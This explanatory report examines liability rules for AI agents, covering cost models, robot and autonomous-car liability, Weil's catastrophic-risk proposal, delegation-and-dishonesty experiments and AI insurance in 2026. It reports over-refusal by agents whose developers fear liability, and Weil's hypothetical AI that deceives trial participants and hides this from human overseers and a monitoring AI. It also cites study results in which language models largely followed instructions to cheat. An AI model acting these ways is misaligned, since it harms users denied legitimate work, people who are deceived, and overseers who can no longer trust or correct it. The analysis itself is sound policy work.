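The user can have a reason to check even when bearing only part of the loss. In this example, checking is worthwhile whenever compensation is reduced by more than 20 per cent.

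The defence weakens the developer's incentives if courts expect too much of users. Suppose a court treated skipping the original $150 check as careless. Many users would skip it anyway, since it costs more than the $100 risk it guards against. The developer would then escape liability for most failures and have less reason to spend the $50. A user should therefore lose compensation only for skipping checks that are worth their cost.

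Juries may also weaken the defence. In many American states, a claimant who is more than half to blame gets nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault for harm involving AI, cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with such a cut-off were less likely to put a victim's share above 50 per cent than juries in states that reduce awards in proportion to fault. Jurors may be adjusting the shares to avoid leaving a victim with nothing, and would have less reason to do so under a proportionate reduction.

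### When prices and contracts make the rule matter less

Under some conditions, user liability and developer liability lead to the same result. Suppose the user is the only person who can be harmed, knows how risky each agent is, and can easily choose another. If the user bears the losses, the careless agent costs them $350, including checking, and the careful one costs them $100. The user would pay up to $250 extra for an improvement that costs the developer $50, so developers would compete to provide it.

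If the developer bears the losses, it adds the $50 of care and $100 of expected compensation to its price. In a competitive market, the user pays $150 a task for care and accidents whoever bears the losses. The two parties could also shift the losses between them by contract, as the economist Ronald Coase argued.

The argument fails if users cannot judge an agent's quality. Someone who sees an agent complete 20 tasks without a failure has learned little, because the careless agent would do the same about 44 per cent of the time and the careful one about 82 per cent. Users who cannot tell the two apart will not pay more for the careful agent, so a developer that spends the extra $50 may lose sales to a cheaper rival. Developer liability reverses the difference in cost, because the careless agent then costs its developer $400 a task in compensation, while the careful agent costs $150 in safety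 work and compensation combined. Users can then choose the cheaper agent without knowing which is safer.

Prices also fail to protect outsiders. The person who bought the misdescribed car was not a customer of the company that ran the seller's agent. If neither the seller nor the company has to compensate the buyer, the seller has no financial reason to pay $50 more for an honest agent, and a contract between the seller and the company is unlikely to change that. The choice of liability rule therefore matters most for harm to outsiders and for faults that customers cannot detect.

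### Robots and autonomous cars

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes "manufacturer residual liability", a rule close to developer liability with a contributory-fault defence. A careless user or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays for every other accident caused by the robot's decisions, even if the robot had no defect.

In their model, society tries to minimise the following cost, alongside the benefits people get from their activities:

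(wz/r) × p(x, y) × L + wx + zy + r

Here L is the loss from an accident and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. The user's care is x and the victim's is y, while w and z are their respective activity levels. The function p gives the effect of their care on the chance of an accident. Research reduces the expected loss, and its cost does not grow with use because a company that has developed a safer algorithm can put it in every robot.

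Under the proposed rule, the manufacturer keeps investing until another dollar of research prevents only a dollar of expected harm. In the model, this happens when research spending, r, equals the square root of wzpL. If people use the robots four times as much and take the same care, the manufacturer should therefore spend twice as much on research.

The case for making the developer of an AI agent responsible grows stronger as the agent becomes more widely used, because the cost of improving its training is spread over more tasks. A $5 million improvement costs $50 a task if the agent performs 100,000 tasks, but only 50 cents a task if it performs 10 million.

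Guerra and colleagues also note that under their rule, careful users pay nothing for the accidents that remain, so they may use robots too much. The manufacturer can correct this by charging for each use. In the worked example, the price of each task would include the $100 of expected compensation, so people would not delegate tasks worth less than the risk they create. A flat monthly subscription would not have this effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly recommends charging for an agent's work by use, plus a premium that depends on how hard the task is to verify.

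The model treats the manufacturer as a single company, so it cannot divide responsibility between a developer and a platform operator. It also assumes that the user has some control, and leaves out robots that work entirely by themselves.

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, finds that strict liability barely changes the incentive for safety when cars are fully autonomous. In his example, two such cars crash and each owner loses $25,000. With no liability, each owner bears that loss and wants a car safe enough to avoid it. If each manufacturer must instead compensate the other car's owner, it passes the $25,000 on to its own customer through a per-mile charge. Each owner still bears $25,000, although the crash costs society $50,000.

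Shavell's solution is to make each manufacturer pay its damages to the state. Owners would then bear both their own losses and the charge, so they would consider the full $50,000 when choosing a car and deciding how far to travel. They could insure against their own losses.

Most failures by AI agents differ from this crash because one side causes the harm and the other suffers it. Shavell thinks strict liability with a contributory-negligence defence may work tolerably well in such cases. Paying the state would also give everyone involved a reason to hide the accident. Shavell expects the electronic records of autonomous cars to prevent this, but an AI agent's records usually belong to the company that would have to pay.

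### Ways to avoid paying without making agents safer

A company that is liable for its agent's failures can reduce its costs by improving the agent, but it may have cheaper options. Users can also respond badly to a rule that protects them. The problems below are predictions based on these incentives, not findings about what companies have done.

If a click makes the user liable, developers have an incentive to add needless approval prompts. In the first example, a prompt saves the developer $150 a task, made up of $50 for care and $100 in expected compensation. If users click without checking, as the approval data suggest many might, the total cost rises from $150 back to $400. Courts could let approval shift liability only for the kinds of prompt in which most users catch planted errors. This would require regular testing, and companies might drop some borderline warnings that would have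 helped a few people.

An agent might hand control back to its user just before harm occurs. For example, it might book non-refundable flights, fail to find a hotel, and return the task an hour before the deadline to cancel. The company could then claim that the user was in charge when the loss occurred. A grace period like the one Widen and Koopman propose for cars would prevent this by keeping the company liable for a time after the handover. But the company would then sometimes pay for a user's own bad decision, and it might make its agent persist with a task that a person would handle better.

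A company could also avoid responsibility by defining the agent's operating domain so narrowly that its promise to accept liability is almost worthless. For example, it might advertise an agent for "all your shopping" but accept liability only for refundable purchases under £20. The best remedy is to hold the company to its advertising and require it to block tasks outside the stated domain, although some users would lose features they were happy to use at their own risk.

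Over-refusal is harder to prevent. Suppose a task is worth $300 to the user and carries $100 of expected liability. The agent should do it, but a company that charges a flat $20 a month would rather it refused. The company pays for harm the agent causes but usually not for the benefits the user misses. An agent that refuses reasonable requests is also badly aligned, because it isn't doing what its user wants. Charging by the task would let the company cover its risk, though some people could no longer afford the service. Lawmakers could also make companies pay for refusing work they had promised to do, but that might lead agents to accept tasks they should decline.

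If liability depends on proof of the company's carelessness, the company has a reason to keep fewer logs, because detailed ones may help the injured person's case. *Acting with AI* argues that missing evidence should not be treated as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Courts could presume that the missing records would have supported the injured person. Guerra and colleagues point out that residual liability also helps, because the manufacturer has to prove that the user was careless and so has a reason to keep good records of what the user did. It has less reason to record its own mistakes. More logging can also reduce privacy, since an agent's records may include its user's emails, medical letters and bank details.

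Protected users may become careless, giving vague instructions or ignoring an obvious error because someone else will pay. A contributory-fault defence gives them a reason to take simple precautions, but it also lets the company argue about the user's fault in every claim. For a $300 loss, that argument could cost more than the loss. A small fixed excess, which the user would pay on each claim as with insurance, would be cheaper to administer but would also charge users who had done nothing wrong.

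The last problem is that some companies cannot pay for the damage their agents cause. Take a start-up with $1 million in assets whose agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected harm is $100,000, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1,000. It would save money by not buying a $20,000 safeguard that removed the danger entirely. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. Either would make the company's promise to pay for damage more credible, but could keep small competitors out of the market.

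### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

Just as a start-up may be unable to pay $100 million in damages, even the largest AI company could not pay for a pandemic that its model had helped to cause. The threat of damages could not fully deter the company, because they would bankrupt it long before they matched the harm, and in an extreme case no courts would remain to award them.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes charging companies for this risk earlier by combining strict liability with two other measures. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, and developers would have to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

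In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It also hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

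The award gives injured people far more than they lost so that developers will consider the whole risk before deployment. Strict liability matters for a similar reason. A developer accused of negligence can point to established safety practices, Weil argues, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. If the developer must pay for harm regardless of the precautions it took, it has a reason to look for better methods.

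The calculation holds only if deployments this dangerous reliably cause a smaller accident. If only one in ten did, a developer would pay an average of $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to rise to $20 billion to provide the full incentive, and many companies could not pay that either.

American courts would also need persuading, because they normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that greatly exceed the compensation. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, whereas in *Benavides* Tesla is appealing against a punitive award of about five times its share of the compensation. Weil recognises both obstacles and thinks state courts or legislators could change the rules.

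Estimating the risk is also difficult. A jury could not easily tell a 0.2 per cent chance from a 0.02 per cent chance, and the difference would change the penalty by $1.8 billion. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the estimate more accurate, and a company cannot respond sensibly to a penalty it cannot predict.

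A more serious doubt is that companies might eliminate near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk, as a supporter of the approach concedes in the online discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. For example, a developer could train a model not to deceive people in clinical trials without stopping it from deceiving them when more is at stake. The supporter proposes basing punitive damages mainly on harms whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Courts would need to understand misalignment well to identify those harms.

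Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. They worry that courts move slowly and that overconfident developers may ignore the threat of damages. Weil would counter overconfidence with compulsory insurance, because a cautious insurer would have to approve the risk before deployment. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers catastrophic risk from frontier agents almost uninsurable in conventional private markets. If no insurer would sell a policy, only developers with enough capital to insure themselves could deploy such models. Weil accepts that some systems would not be deployed, but insurers might refuse to cover even a safe system because they cannot calculate a price.

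A smaller obligation might be easier to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. American nuclear law works in a similar way, requiring power companies to insure up to a limit. A limit makes compensation more certain, but Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because society would bear the losses above the limit, which are the ones developers most need a reason to prevent.

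Weil acknowledges that liability cannot address some harms, such as election disinformation, and that it works poorly across borders. Liability seems most useful for dangers that first appear as smaller failures of the same kind. For dangers without such warning signs, a government would have to set requirements before deployment.

### Evidence on delegation and dishonesty

Economic models assume that people respond to costs, but people also care about behaving honestly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, in four main studies, on how delegating to a machine affects this concern for honesty.

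In the first two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. They could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave the job to a simple computer program in one of three ways:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
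| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could set a goal without spelling out the lie. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid telling the machine exactly what to do. Only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so the last figure may overstate the cheating. But the main results also held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports.

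The third study used language models. Researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for both human and machine agents, then recruited 975 people to act as the human agents. When people wrote in ordinary language, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But the machines were much more likely than the humans to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time. A fourth study found a similar gap when participants could under-report income to avoid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of such instructions, although refusing cost them money, while machines followed about 60 to 95 per cent.

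A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models in the die-rolling task. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's message. Such bans are hard to apply widely because someone has to anticipate each kind of dishonesty and write a ban against it.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently. The stakes were also tiny, and nobody faced a fine or a lawsuit, so the experiments do not show how liability would change behaviour. But they suggest a danger in the rule that users are responsible for instructions and companies for execution. If setting a vague goal always moved responsibility to the company, users would have a legal reason to be vague as well as a psychological one. This is another reason to make the user's responsibility depend on what they wanted. The results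 on how the models behaved support making companies responsible too, since only companies can make an agent refuse by default.

### Evidence on product liability, safety and innovation

No study appears to have tested whether making companies liable improves the alignment of their AI agents. The economic argument that it does is plausible, but the size and even the direction of the effect in practice are unknown.

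Research on other products gives mixed results. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) found that among American manufacturers, low to moderate liability costs went with more product innovation and very high costs with less. Companies may respond to moderate liability by designing safer products, and to very high liability by dropping products.

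*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines a sharp rise in liability risk for companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell substantially, even though the risk had risen for the suppliers rather than the implant makers. Something similar could happen with AI agents. If medical customers bring a model developer little revenue and most of its lawsuits, the developer may stop licensing its model to them, and even a careful start-up that relied on the model would lose its product.

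Liability may also add little safety where companies already have other reasons to be careful. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that market pressure and regulation often provide much of the incentive to make widely sold products safe. AI agents are less regulated than cars or medicines, and users find their quality harder to judge, so liability might have a larger effect on their safety.

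*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) describes manufacturers' concerns about liability as one of the greatest obstacles to deploying autonomous cars faster. This assessment is based on legal doctrine and earlier cases involving vehicles. Slower deployment leads to more or fewer deaths depending on whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

New laws may eventually provide better evidence. For example, researchers could compare agents' serious errors before and after the EU's revised product liability rules apply. This would be difficult because companies release new models every few months, so an improvement might reflect a better model rather than the law. Comparing Europe with other regions might not help, because companies often sell the same model everywhere, and one that made its agent safer for European customers would probably make it safer for everyone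 else too.

### Insurance for AI agents in 2026

Insurance determines how much of a liability rule's incentive reaches a developer. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with expected losses of $100 a task, and half are careless, with expected losses of $400. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone about $250, so a developer who spends $50 on care gets no reduction in premium. If the insurer can tell them apart, it charges careful developers $100 and careless ones $400, so spending $50 on care lowers a developer's premium by $300. Compulsory insurance therefore improves alignment only if insurers can measure how well aligned a system is.

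Insurers have so far moved mainly to limit their exposure. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big "I". That definition would probably cover most agents built on language models. One exclusion applies to injury and property damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A property firm with this exclusion in its policy might have no cover for damage to the bookshop that its agent flooded.

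By July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) reports that another insurer, Berkley, has written its own "absolute" AI exclusion. The law firm adds that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses, such as those from a failed logistics system.

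Many other policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that, as of December 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but warned that widespread exclusions could change this quickly.

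Some insurers see a business opportunity in this coverage gap. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy is meant for situations that standard cyber and general liability policies do not cover (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). Most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026).

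Insurers need a way to tell safer agents from riskier ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes how ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, had its agents tested with simulated attacks to earn a certificate called AIUC-1. The results gave insurers evidence on which to base cover. If such tests predict real failures, developers could get lower premiums by making their agents safer. Otherwise, developers will learn to get lower premiums by passing the tests without making their agents safer.

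*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is fairly optimistic about insuring ordinary agents, because enough companies build and use them for insurers to spread the risk. But many of those agents run on the same few models, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims at once. It proposes that insurers exclude or cap some of these losses. That would keep insurers solvent, but it would leave companies, or the people their agents harm, to bear losses that the model developer is best placed to prevent.
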